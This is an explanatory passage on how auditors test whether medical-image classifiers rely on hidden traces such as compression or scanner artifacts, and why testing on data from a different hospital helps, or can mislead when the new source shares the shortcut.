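An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on a trace by changing the trace. For example, the auditor could save 1,000 radiographs with one hospital's export settings and again with another's, then count how many diagnoses change. This test is easy to run and doesn't alter the anatomy, but it is imperfect because a second round of compression only partly covers the traces of earlier processing. Camera and scanner traces are harder to change because the auditor needs two images of the same thing. Pathologists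 can scan a slide twice, but a second radiograph exposes the patient to more radiation.

Testing on data from another source requires no guess about the trace, so it is the best protection against cues that nobody suspects. Researchers used such tests to learn that the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks depended on where the images came from. But a fall in accuracy is not enough to identify the cause, since the new patients may also be sicker or older.

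A stable result on a new source can also mislead if that source shares the shortcut. In the 2025 frequency study, classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with added noise or blur, which largely keep the original textures, but worse on paintings, cartoons and toys. A second hospital with the same scanner and export software would be a similarly weak test, so a source with different equipment and processing is a better choice for an audit.
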